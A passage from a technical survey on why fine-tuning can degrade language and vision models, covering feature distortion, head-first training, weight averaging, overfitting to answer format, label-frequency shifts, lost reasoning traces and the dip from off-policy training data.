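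The exceptions mostly fit the theory. Fine-tuning did better than linear probing on two of the ten datasets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose creators designed them to resemble the training data closely. It also did better when Kumar and colleagues used a weaker pretrained model to recognize animals, scoring 71 percent out-of-distribution against 66 percent for linear probing, as expected if the starting features are not worth preserving. Linear probing did better in-distribution only on the sketches, perhaps because that dataset was fairly small, with about 20,000 images.

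Early stopping didn't close the gap between fine-tuning and linear probing. Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate that gave each method its best accuracy on the out-of-distribution test itself, which no developer could do in practice. Fine-tuning still reached only 61.3 percent, compared with 67.1 percent for linear probing.

In direct measurements on the animal task, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The in-distribution features moved farther, as predicted, but the difference is small. In the simplified model, features outside the span don't move at all, while in this network the out-of-distribution features moved almost 90 percent as far as the in-distribution ones. The proof therefore describes an extreme case of what happens in a real network.

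The training sets in these experiments ranged from 20,000 images to over a million, so none of the fine-tunes were light in the number of examples. With very little data, the theory allows errors in-distribution too, because new inputs from the same source may also fall outside the span. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which linear probing could beat fine-tuning with very few images per class, but fine-tuning won on all 11 datasets with more than 30 per class.

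### Training the head first

If an untrained head causes the problem, an obvious remedy is to train the head first. Kumar and colleagues did this with linear probing, then fine-tuned the whole network. In the worked example, the head would reach 2 in the first stage, leaving zero error, so the second stage would change nothing. Training the head only part of the way helps partially. If the head is at 1.5 when fine-tuning starts, the model ends up predicting 1.26 for (0, 1), which is closer to 1.6 than 0.81 is.

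On the image datasets, head-first training averaged 85.7 percent accuracy in-distribution and 68.9 percent out-of-distribution, better than either method alone. On the animal task, it changed the features about one-twentieth as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found a second reason why linear probing before fine-tuning works. They studied RoBERTa, a language model that needs a new head for classification, and approximated its training by a linear model around the starting weights. In this approximation, the change in the features is proportional to the size of the head's weights, and the resulting change in the output is proportional to the square of that size. A larger head therefore needs smaller feature changes to produce the same change in output. On RTE, a dataset about whether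 one sentence follows from another, linear probing increased the size of the head's weights from 0.8 to 31, while ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed it. However, a large head can make the model overconfident.

LoRA doesn't remove the need to train the new head first. Tomihari and Sato found that RoBERTa's features moved by 10.6 on RTE when they trained a LoRA add-on and the head together, and by 4.6 when they trained the head first.

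### Averaging the old and new weights

Comparing fine-tuning with linear probing is useful for the theory, but it isn't a comparison with the starting model. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, starting from its caption-based head, and tested it on five collections of different images, such as sketches and sculptures of the same objects.

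They then averaged the weights of the two models, using

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

where θ₀ stands for the starting weights, θ₁ for the fine-tuned weights, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of the five other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Only the head trained | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Everything trained | 86.2 | 68.6 |
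| Average of the first and third models, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |

Full fine-tuning lowered CLIP's score on the other collections by almost 5 points, which is a regression in the sense used here. Training only the head lowered it by less than 1 point, so most of the loss appeared only when the features could change. Averaging raised the score on the other collections above its level before fine-tuning and kept the whole gain on ImageNet. As in the Cantonese experiments, the score on the trained task was a poor indicator of losses elsewhere. Two learning rates produced models within 0.3 points of each other on ImageNet but up to 8 points apart on the other collections.

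When only the head differs between the two models, averaging their weights is the same as averaging the scores they give to each answer. Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model tended to score its top answer further ahead of the rest on ImageNet, while the zero-shot model did so on most of the other datasets. The averaged model's answer therefore tends to match that of whichever model is more reliable for the image. Nobody has an equally simple explanation for why averaging whole networks works. It normally fails for two networks trained separately from random weights, and seems to work here because fine-tuning keeps the weights in the same region as those of the starting model.

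Later results are mixed. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a CLIP-style model trained on one collection of bird photographs. In a single run, averaging with α = 0.5 raised one of the model's scores on a different bird collection from 71.6 to 82.3, while the matching score on the training collection stayed at about 91.

The trade-off looks worse in a language model that learned mostly new material. *MemSFT* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-14B with a LoRA add-on for biology tasks. Scaling the add-on down before merging it has the same effect as averaging. At 20 percent strength, the model scored 8.3 on biology and averaged 83.2 on five general tests. At 60 percent it scored 27.4 and 82.2, and at 80 percent it scored 31.2 and 78.0. Most of the last drop came from one general test, which fell from 82.6 to 63.8. No strength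 kept both the full biology gain and the full general ability. *CFA* (2026) similarly concludes that a small vision-language model trained with reinforcement learning to navigate loses some of the new skill when its weights are moved back towards their starting values.

Averaging can help even when the starting model does the task poorly. Wortsman and colleagues found gains over the fine-tuned model on satellite and wildlife photographs, where zero-shot CLIP scored under 30 percent. But averaging does require a starting model with a usable head, which most language models have.

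### Language models start with a trained head

In a language model, the head is the final matrix that turns the last layer's activations into a score for every possible next token. Fine-tuning normally starts with the head learned in pretraining, so the assumption of an untrained head fails, except for classifiers built on models like BERT and RoBERTa.

In the worked example, a model whose head is already 2 fits the training example, so fine-tuning changes it only if the training answers differ from its predictions. Suppose a new dataset gives 1.8 as the target for (1, 0). By the same calculation as before, the head rises to 2.09, the first feature weight rises to 0.86, and the prediction for (0, 1) moves from 1.6 to 1.67. If the new rule applies only to inputs like (1, 0), the correct answer for (0, 1) is still 1.6, and the model has become slightly worse. If the new task scales all answers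 up by half, the correct answer is 2.4, and the model has adapted far too little. Linear probing would predict 2.4 in both cases, which is correct only in the second.

Early stopping also works differently with a trained head. When the correct answer for (0, 1) is still 1.6, the error on that input starts at zero and grows during training, so stopping early limits the damage. Jin and colleagues saw something similar in their card-game experiment, though their model first had to learn the task. It had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50, well before its accuracy under the changed rule peaked. This doesn't contradict the image experiments, which used a new head and linear probing as the comparison.

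An untrained head may make distortion worse, but out-of-distribution performance can fall even when the head is already trained. Wortsman and colleagues started fine-tuning from CLIP's working head, and the model still lost 5 points on unfamiliar images.

The argument about missing directions also partly carries over. The gradient for any weight matrix is a sum of terms that each contain an input to that layer, so the gradient is zero along any direction absent from those inputs. But different texts produce heavily overlapping activations, so hardly any text has activations entirely outside the span of those from the training data. Common optimizers such as Adam also rescale each entry of the gradient separately, which can spread changes into directions the data never contained. Fine-tuning a language model should therefore change its features more for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar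 ones, but it will probably change both.

### Which layers change

The experiments in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) come closest to isolating the effect of fine-tuning without a new head. Billa ran 240 fine-tunes of 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all with their original head or no head. Billa then compared activations before and after training at seven depths, on the same 290 inputs. In 189 of 190 ordinary runs, the change increased towards the output. The last layer accounted for 98 to 100 percent of this change in GPT-2 and OPT, and 41 percent in the encoder BERT-base.

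Later layers might change more only because they receive larger updates. Billa tested this by rescaling the updates so that every layer's weights changed by the same proportion at each step. With ordinary next-token training, the tendency of later layers to change more became slightly stronger in GPT-2, vanished in the 160-million-parameter Pythia, and was present again in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. Update size therefore explains only part of the pattern. The change also tended to concentrate more near the output when the new training objective was further from the original one, which fits the idea that a mismatch between the model's current output and the required output drives the change.

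In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in instruction-tuned models. They compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, a similarity measure that equals 1 for matching representations stayed above 0.98 until layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer.

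Zhao and colleagues also trained LoRA add-ons in only some of the layers. OLMo2-7B scored 37.5 percent on school mathematics when they adapted one inner fifth of its layers, and 28 percent when they adapted all of them. Adapting only the layers nearest the output worked badly. This is useful evidence about where a model learns a task best, but weaker evidence about forgetting. On one text collection, the 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 14.54 after tuning the middle layers and 14.70 after tuning all of them. They also swapped blocks of layers between the raw and fine-tuned models, but in the examples they give, the swaps changed accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points.

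Chopra's finer measurements mostly follow the same pattern. After training on sentence meaning, the fine-grained features at an early layer still had a similarity of 0.87, much higher than at the late layer. Some of the disturbed features were unrelated to the trained task. Safety training was an exception and disproportionately affected earlier layers.

None of these three studies tests the theory's central claim, which would require comparing how much the activations change for familiar and unfamiliar inputs and checking whether the difference predicts the loss in accuracy. Billa used one set of general inputs for all runs, and Chopra measured each model on examples of its own training task. Billa's similarity score and one of Zhao and colleagues' scores ignore rotation, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the rest of the network can still use the representation. *A Step Towards Forgetting*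 (2026) describes experiments that rotate a model's activations while keeping all distances between them the same. The later layers can still behave differently because they depend on the original orientation.

### Whether the internal changes cause the loss

Fine-tuning might instead leave the representation usable and only make some tokens more likely. In *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, Yang (2026) tested a simple version of this explanation on 14 pairs of models, each consisting of a starting model and a further-trained version that had become worse at predicting web text. Yang tried to repair the further-trained models by adding a fixed bonus or penalty to each token's score and rescaling all the scores. This recovered at most 36 percent of the loss. Even that figure may overstate the effect of a fixed shift, because the same repair recovered 29 percent in a simulation with purely random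 damage. A fixed shift in the output evidently doesn't explain most of the loss, but the test can't rule out a shift that depends on the prompt.

More direct evidence comes from undoing part of the change. Singular value decomposition breaks a weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Jin and colleagues found that fine-tuning hardly changed the strengths but rotated the directions. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports that in a Qwen model, out-of-distribution accuracy rose as more of the strongest directions were rotated back to their starting positions, and levelled off after about 512. A Llama model showed a noisier version of the same trend. Restoring the first and last layers helped more than restoring the middle ones, so early layers can contribute to the loss of accuracy even though they change least.

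Some recovery is unsurprising, since restoring every direction would nearly recreate the starting model, but restoring only the strongest directions was enough. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead penalizes rotation of the strongest directions during training. On mathematical reasoning data, this method balanced in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance better than standard fine-tuning did, and it better preserved the starting model's representations.

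For language models, there is good evidence that changes inside the network cause part of the drop in out-of-distribution performance, and that limiting or reversing those changes helps. The specific mechanism that Kumar and colleagues proved applies mainly to classifiers with a new output layer, which causes training to move the features of familiar inputs away from the rest. Their theory also explains little about in-distribution losses, because it predicts that fine-tuning will do better there than linear probing if there is enough data to cover the inputs. If a language model gets worse on new examples of the task it trained on, the cause is more likely to be what it learned to produce from the training answers.

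## Overfitting to the format of the answers

A model fine-tuned on reference answers learns both their content and their format. The content is what makes each answer right for its input. The format is what the answers share regardless of input: their length, style, language, punctuation and capitalization, and any fixed set of labels. A model overfits to the format when it keeps using it for other tasks, where it doesn't belong.

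Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) introduced this idea as "format specialization" in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*. They tuned mT5 XXL, a raw pretrained model with 13 billion parameters, on the 2,490 training examples of RTE, a dataset that labels whether one sentence follows from another as "True" or "False". After 300 steps, or nearly eight passes over the data, the model answered "True" or "False" to 90 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, even though each prompt included a worked example with an ordinary answer. After 500 steps, it gave one of those two answers to over 99 percent of requests to translate English into German.

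A fine-tuned model can produce the right content in the wrong format. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of mT5 to translate English into French. When they then asked it to translate a sentence into German, it translated the sentence into French. When they asked where Harley-Davidson has its headquarters, it repeated the question over and over, each time followed by the correct answer, "Milwaukee, Wisconsin". This counted as wrong because the scoring required an exact match. These examples were hand-picked, so they can't show how often fine-tuning leaves the knowledge intact.

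### Why the format comes first

Every training example pushes the model towards the shared format, but the content it pushes towards varies from example to example. For a one-token answer, a training step raises the score of the reference token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability, and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's own probability. Suppose the starting model gives "True" and "False" a probability of 0.01 each, and the two answers are equally common in the data. Each example then raises the score of the correct answer in proportion to 0.99 and lowers the score of the other in proportion to only 0.01, so at first both scores rise on average.

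| | "True" | "False" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training, reference answer "True" | +0.99 | −0.01 | −0.98 |
| Start of training, reference answer "False" | −0.01 | +0.99 | −0.98 |
| Average push at the start | +0.49 | +0.49 | −0.98 |
| Later, reference answer "True" | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Later, reference answer "False" | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Average push later | 0 | 0 | 0 |

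At the start, the average update is large and favours both labels over all other tokens, whatever the input. Once the model gives each label a probability of 0.5, the updates cancel on average, and the loss can fall further only if the model links the labels to what the sentences mean. The early updates also affect other tasks, because the data contain no examples where any other token is correct.

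Wang and colleagues tested this account by shuffling the labels of RTE, which keeps the format but makes the labels unrelated to the sentences. They computed the gradient on the same batches with the true labels and with the shuffled ones. At step 0, the two gradients had a cosine similarity close to 1, so the first update would have been almost the same with random labels. By step 400, when nearly all the model's trivia answers were "True" or "False", the similarity had fallen to about 0.2. The match at step 0 can't be explained by the shuffled labels that are still correct by chance, because only about half are correct, and the other half push the content of the answers the opposite way.

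A more controlled experiment also found that surface patterns change first. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar with four levels of rules, from the visible tokens up to the structure of the whole sequence. They then continued training on sequences that used only half the rules. The models stopped using the missing rules level by level, starting with those closest to the visible tokens. The time this took grew as

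t ∼ m^(ℓ/2)

where ℓ is the level of the rule and m is the number of rules kept for each symbol. With three rules kept, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below. Luo and colleagues explain this by the size of the first gradient step, which is the difference between the new and old probabilities of the next token, as in the table above. They note that the argument strictly holds only for the lowest level. They also trained a model on English and French and then tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps, well before its internal representation of French deteriorated.

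### Keeping the format out of the weights

If the model learns the format first, a small removable component could learn it instead, before the model's own weights change. Wang and colleagues did this by first freezing the model and training a soft prompt, a set of 100 vectors placed in front of the input as if they were extra words. They then froze the soft prompt, left it attached and trained the model. Because the soft prompt already produced the format, fitting it required less change to the weights. For tasks with a different format, the user removes the soft prompt. The method resembles training a new classifier's head first, in that a small part of the system adapts before the rest can change.

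The table shows mT5's results after training on RTE. The RTE test uses no worked examples, and the other tests use one each. Each test has its own scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | Starting model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (trained task) | 47.7 | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| CB (a similar task about sentence meaning) | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 |
| TriviaQA | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 |
| Summaries of news articles | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
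| Average of all eight untrained tests | 17.5 | 15.4 | 20.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average by only 2 points, although six of the eight scores fell almost to zero. The large gain on CB, which has nearly the same format as RTE, offset most of these losses in the average.

The order of training was essential. When Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the model together, the TriviaQA score was 0.8. But the soft prompt probably absorbed more than format. With the model frozen, the soft prompt alone reached 91.3 percent on RTE, so it must also have brought out most of the skill the task needs. Anyone who wanted only that task could have stopped there, without changing the model. The second stage mattered more on a set of science questions, where it raised accuracy from 73.6 to 81.6 percent.

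The two-stage method also didn't fully solve the problem. After two-stage training on translation into French, mT5 translated into German and Romanian much better than before, but its score for news summaries fell from 6.4 to 1.5. PaLM 8B started out better at the other tasks, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same translation task lowered its average on the eight tests from 26.1 to 17.8. The two-stage method lowered it to 22.4, preventing a little over half of the loss.

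A written instruction can sometimes replace the soft prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers in capitalized Spanish, with an instruction to respond in Spanish in every training prompt. Once the instruction was removed, the model tended to write in capitals but not in Spanish. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) repeated the test on the same model and found that the instruction suppressed both habits, with the share of answers in capitals falling from 97.2 to 2.5 percent. An instruction can therefore keep a format from becoming the default, but it may not be possible to choose which part of the format it affects.

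Varying the format of the training answers is another option. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) reports that tuning GLM4-9B on several answer formats raised its accuracy in all of them. Tuning on a mixture with less than half as much data kept 72 percent of the gain in consistency across formats, which suggests that the variety of formats mattered more than the amount of data.

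### Checking whether the format is to blame

Worked examples in the prompt can reveal that a fine-tuned model's errors come from the answer format. In *OraclePhys*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA add-ons for Qwen3-8B on about 3,800 descriptions of steel building frames. One version learned only to say whether a frame stayed within a deformation limit. When asked to rank the storeys by deformation, it put the right storey first 15 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the untuned model. With two worked rankings in the prompt, the tuned model scored 32 percent and the untuned model 30 percent. The examples told the model little about mechanics but removed the apparent loss, so the loss came from the format.

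Li and colleagues also trained a version of the model on randomly ordered rankings, which taught it the format of the answer but not the content. It scored 24 percent without worked examples, about the same as the untuned model, so learning the format alone did not improve its grasp of mechanics.

A model whose score recovers when it is given worked examples still has the skill, but it may still have the skill even if its score stays low. The mT5 model kept answering "True" or "False" despite the worked example in each prompt.

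The way a test scores answers can also hide a format fault. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) tuned many checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo on sets of 6,000 examples. Training on classification lowered scores on writing tasks, such as summarizing, by an average of 61.4 percent, while training on writing tasks left classification scores practically unchanged. But they scored classification by comparing the probabilities of the permitted labels, so a model that would have written a paragraph instead of a label could still get full marks. The untuned model was also guessing on these classification tasks, so its scores had little room to fall. The results are therefore good evidence that training on short answers can damage longer ones, but weak evidence that training on longer answers leaves short ones intact. For tests that do score the written answer, *The Calibration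 Floor* (2026) offers bounds on how much of a change in accuracy comes from unreadable answers.

### Sensitivity to the wording of the instruction

Training prompts have a format too, so fine-tuning with a single instruction might make a model depend on its exact wording. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tested this on Qwen3 models that judge whether a passage answers a search query. Choi trained LoRA adapters on 10,000 query-passage pairs, using one instruction per model, then tested each model with ten other wordings. Instruction sensitivity was defined as the standard deviation of the model's ranking score (from 0 to 1) across those ten wordings. The table gives results for a short training instruction and for a longer one that defines relevance in detail.

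| Model | Before tuning | After tuning with the short instruction | After tuning with the long instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Fine-tuning made the two smaller models 54 to 71 percent less sensitive to wording. In the merchant extraction study, two prompts that gave very different results before tuning also gave nearly the same results after it. For the 8B model, neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two training instructions is. Gemma-2-9B showed a similar but inconclusive difference, and Mistral-7B showed none.

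Tuning the 8B model with the long instruction raised its mean score across the ten wordings from 0.710 to 0.729, but its score fell on two of them. The larger drop, from 0.702 to 0.690, came with the shortest test instruction. A drop there would be expected if the model had adapted to long instructions, but scores varied by more than that across the three training runs, so it may be due to chance.

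The measured effect of tuning also depended on how Choi read the model's answers. On a second task, about product searches, the 8B model's sensitivity appeared to rise after tuning when Choi used its written answers, but the rise largely disappeared when Choi compared the probabilities of the two labels instead. Almost all the written answers were valid labels, so format failures can't explain the difference.

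Sun and Dredze's results also count against the idea that fine-tuning makes a model depend on its training prompts. Their tuned Llama3-8B did about as well with a plain written instruction as with the training format. Early checkpoints of OLMo did need the training format, which suggests that a model must be good at following instructions before tuning to handle a different prompt afterwards.

### Right format, wrong frequency

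A tuned model can use only the permitted labels and still choose one of them too often. This fault is related to format overfitting, because the model learns a property of the whole dataset and applies it where it doesn't hold. Unlike format overfitting, it produces answers that look normal, and it needs a different remedy.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied the problem with Qwen3-8B. The model had to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent at a given point in a group conversation. Speaking is right about 13 percent of the time. Suppose a model learns from data in which it is right 50 percent of the time, and the evidence for speaking is otherwise the same. The odds it gives to speaking are then too high by a factor of

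(0.50 / 0.50) / (0.13 / 0.87) ≈ 6.7

The model gives a 63 percent probability to a moment that should get 20 percent, so it speaks when it should stay silent. It still ranks the moments in the same order, so raising the threshold for speaking would correct the error without further training.

Mendi and Bent tuned copies of the model on data with different shares of "speak" answers. They kept the model's own written reasoning in the training text but counted only the final decision in the loss. Macro F1 fell from 0.536 before tuning to 0.372 with 38 percent "speak" answers and 0.357 with 50 percent. The models still wrote out their reasoning about 99 percent of the time. They also measured how often a model rates a moment to speak above a moment to stay silent, which would be 0.5 by chance. This was 0.64 before tuning and 0.66 with the 50 percent mixture.

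The researchers attribute the drop to the shifted frequency, but that probably explains only part of it, because F1 also fell to 0.455 when the training data had the correct share of 13 percent. They did not measure the ranking for that copy. With 400 test items, some of the drop may also be due to chance.

### When a short answer leaves no room for working

Length is part of the format, and it limits how much a model can work out before it answers. A model that writes "340 + 68" while computing 17 × 24 can use those numbers in its next step. If training has taught it to reply with a single number, it must get to 408 without writing them down. A wrong answer is then a real error that a better parsing script can't fix, but the model may still be able to do the multiplication when it writes out the steps.

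Having the tuned model write out its working shows whether it has lost a skill or only adopted a format that leaves the working out. If it then matches the starting model on the same questions, it has lost only the habit of working through them. If it writes complete working and still does worse, the skill itself has suffered. Testing the starting model without working also helps, because it shows how much the short format reduces accuracy before any training.

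Mendi and Bent ran nearly this comparison. They trained another copy of Qwen3-8B on answers that gave only the decision, without reasoning, and tested it with and without thinking mode, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. The table shows macro F1.

| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.096 | 0.536 |
| After tuning on decisions alone | 0.620 | 0.367 |

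The tuned model did best when it answered directly, as it had in training, but its score with thinking on fell well below the starting model's. Prompting it to reason, or beginning the reasoning for it, lowered the score further, so it seems to have lost more than the habit of reasoning. But with thinking on, the tuned model also spoke at 62 percent of the moments when it should have stayed silent, up from 23 percent. Part of the drop could therefore come from a change in how often it chose to speak, and Mendi and Bent don't report the ranking measure that would separate this change from a loss of ability.

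A model may not think even when thinking mode is on. In *GRADE* (2026), an experiment on evaluating AI tutors, a model tuned only on labels scored 0.72 with thinking off and 0.22 with it on. With thinking on, the model left its reasoning empty and then wrote out solutions to mathematics problems instead of giving labels. A low score like this can't show whether the model still reasons well, because the model produced no reasoning.

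Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, therefore counted how often each model produced a complete piece of reasoning, and scored those answers separately. They trained LoRA add-ons for four reasoning models on chemistry questions. The training answers included explanations but had nothing in the separate section where these models normally reason. Qwen3-8B stopped reasoning on chemistry questions altogether, yet its accuracy on them improved. On school mathematics, it still reasoned in 60 percent of its answers. Its accuracy there was 80 percent overall but 98 percent among the answers with complete reasoning, so it got only about 53 percent of the remaining questions right.

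This suggests that the model lost a habit, but it may have kept reasoning on the easier questions, which would make the 98 percent misleading. Checking the starting model's accuracy on the same two groups of questions would show whether those questions were easier.

A change in markup alone also had a large effect. Twist and colleagues trained each model on two versions of the same chemistry answers, one with an empty reasoning section and one without it. Llama-R1-8B reasoned in all its mathematics answers after training with the empty section, and in 58 percent of them after training without it. An empty section contains no mathematics or chemistry, so the difference must come from the format.

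Losing the reasoning does little harm when the task doesn't need it. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) describes Qwen3 models that learned to assign medical codes to German tumour diagnoses. After tuning, they no longer used thinking mode, but they were more accurate than the untuned models were with thinking on or off. Thinking had not helped the untuned models. Training on short answers is riskier when problems need several steps, and even terse human solutions to school mathematics might teach a model to skip some steps.

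The clearest sign that fine-tuning can damage a skill comes from an attempt to fix the problem. Twist and colleagues put an empty reasoning section in the training text but left it out of the loss, so that training no longer rewarded the model for skipping its reasoning. Qwen3-8B then kept reasoning on mathematics, with little change in overall performance. Llama-R1-8B also reasoned more often than after its usual training, but its mathematics accuracy fell, even among answers with complete reasoning.

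## Learning from answers the model would not have written

Training answers can suit a task perfectly and still be unlike anything the model would write. Off-policy data are training answers that come from a person or another model, such as replies a company collects from its staff. On-policy data are answers sampled from the model being trained, usually with the wrong ones filtered out. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a language model's actions are its tokens. Data can be more or less off-policy. A larger model from the same family may write much like the model being trained, and even the model's own answers become slightly off-policy as soon as training changes it.

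### Why the loss can fall while errors rise

The loss scores each token given the earlier reference tokens, so the model is trained on the sixth line of a solution only after five correct ones. In use, the model has no reference and must continue its own text, mistakes included. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, calls the prompt plus the text so far a state. Supervised fine-tuning trains on states from the dataset, which the model may rarely reach by itself, so the loss doesn't measure how well the model recovers from its own errors.

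Suppose a solution takes ten steps, each one token long, and a single wrong step ruins the answer. The starting model solves such problems well in its own words, but it would rarely word a solution the way the reference does. After a little training, it writes in the reference style, where it makes more mistakes than in its own.

| | Probability of each reference step | Loss on the reference solution | Chance that each step the model writes is right | Chance of a right answer |
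|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 12.0 | 0.98 | 82% |
| After a little training | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 35% |

The loss falls by more than nine tenths and accuracy by more than half. If further training raised the chance of getting each step right to 0.99, accuracy would reach 90 percent, higher than at the start. So a dataset that at first makes a model worse can eventually improve it with more training.

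### Training on the test problems

Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on the Job*, observed such a drop under conditions that should have favoured fine-tuning. To prepare a model for a given set of problems, they trained it on related ones, which they call a test-time curriculum. To show why they used reinforcement learning for this, they also tried supervised fine-tuning on the test problems themselves.

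Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished assistant, on problems from two mathematics competitions, AMC23 and AIME25, with long solutions written by QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model. Accuracy on these same problems dropped close to 0 percent and took hundreds of steps to start rising. After 200 steps, the model's solutions contained long runs of a single word, such as "actually" or "numerator", even though its predictions of the reference text had improved smoothly throughout. The model had learned to stop and reconsider, as QwQ does, but not yet what to do next. QwQ's solutions can work as training material, since another group obtained a strong model, OpenThinker3-7B, by training the same assistant to convergence on a large set of them.

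Hübotter and colleagues then checked whether the drop was specific to QwQ's style. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the short, human-written solutions in the test set of GSM8K, a collection of school math problems. After one epoch, the model had seen every test problem with its solution, yet it scored well below its starting level on those problems.

In one problem, the tallest of three trees is 108 feet high, and the middle one is 6 feet shorter than half of that. Before training, the model halved 108 to get 54, then subtracted 6 to get 48. After training, it wrote that 108/2 − 6 = 60. The human solution uses the same compact expression, which leaves out the 54, but has the right result. The model had copied this layout and could no longer do the calculation. It then took a quarter of 60 instead of 48, so its final answer was 15 feet instead of 12.

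A single example can't show how many of the errors were of this kind. But the training and test problems were identical, so unfamiliar questions can't explain either drop. The later rise is harder to interpret, because a model trained repeatedly on the answers to a test can raise its score by memorizing them.

### The dip and the recovery

To see whether skills return on problems outside the training data, one has to train a model for longer and keep testing it. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a raw pretrained model, for eight passes over 20,480 mathematics problems. Each problem came with a long solution by Qwen3-32B, including its false starts and checks, and they kept only solutions with the correct final answer.

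After one pass, the model was much better at mathematics. It had improved little on some coding and science tests, and had got worse at following precise instructions and answering open-ended requests. With more training, most of these scores recovered and ended above the starting model's, but the same training made the model easier to misuse. Mathematics scores sometimes dipped too, but more briefly.

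Answer length rose sharply at first and then declined, and scores tended to be lowest when answers were longest. Copies of the model saved early in training kept exploring unproductive approaches, while later ones reached correct answers in less text. The dip in scores also appeared when the learning rate stayed constant, when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions, and in other model families.

Ren and colleagues also tested whether the recovery came from more steps or from seeing the same examples again. The three trained models in the table all took 640 steps. The first two used 32 examples per step, and the last used 256. Scores are percentages.

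| Training data | AIME24 (mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| 20,000 examples, once | 48.0 | 46.8 | 45.4 | 59.8 |
| 2,500 examples, eight times | 61.7 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 examples, eight times | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |

Repeating 2,500 examples eight times worked better than training once on 20,000, and it nearly removed the loss in instruction following. This agrees with the earlier finding that repetition helped Olmo3-7B. Kopiczko and colleagues identified part of the reason. Their models finished only 24 percent of their solutions within the 30,000-token limit after one pass, but about 89 percent after 32 passes. An unfinished solution has no final answer to score, so a model may reason fairly well and still fail because it hasn't learned to stop.

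These results suggest that in light fine-tuning, training for few steps is riskier than training on few examples. One pass over 2,500 examples at 32 examples per step takes about 80 steps, and a developer who stops there may well be testing the model near the bottom of the dip.

### When more training does not help

Some training answers leave a model worse even after repeated passes through the data. Ren and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems with solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection. People wrote these solutions, which are mostly short and of mixed quality, often with missing steps. After eight passes, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, had fallen from 77.8 to 74.8 percent. Coding fell from 37.5 to 20.4 percent and instruction following from 64.2 to 52.8. The scores recovered little or not at all during training. A drop of 3 points on 500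 problems could be chance in one model, but Qwen3-8B-Base also lost 4.3 points on MATH500, and InternLM2.5-20B lost 8.

Short solutions are not harmful in themselves. When Ren and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model on Qwen3-32B's answers with the exploratory reasoning removed, leaving only the final step-by-step solutions, its score rose to 82.4 percent. They attribute the difference from the NuminaMath result to the quality of the solutions. But Qwen3-32B is closely related to the trained model, so its solutions may have helped partly because they were closer to how that model already writes. This objection is somewhat weaker because InternLM, a model from another family, showed the same pattern.

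The quality of a training solution depends on more than whether its final answer is correct. Kopiczko and colleagues split Qwen3-8B's solutions into correct and incorrect ones and trained a copy of Olmo3-7B on each group. After 16 passes through the data, the copy trained on incorrect solutions scored 29.3 percent on graduate-level science questions, while the copy trained on correct ones scored 23.4 percent. A long attempt that ends in a mistake may still contain many useful steps, whereas a correct solution that skips steps teaches the model to skip them.

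Small models may not recover even with good data. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ended with marginal gains or losses on every test, and its answers stayed long.

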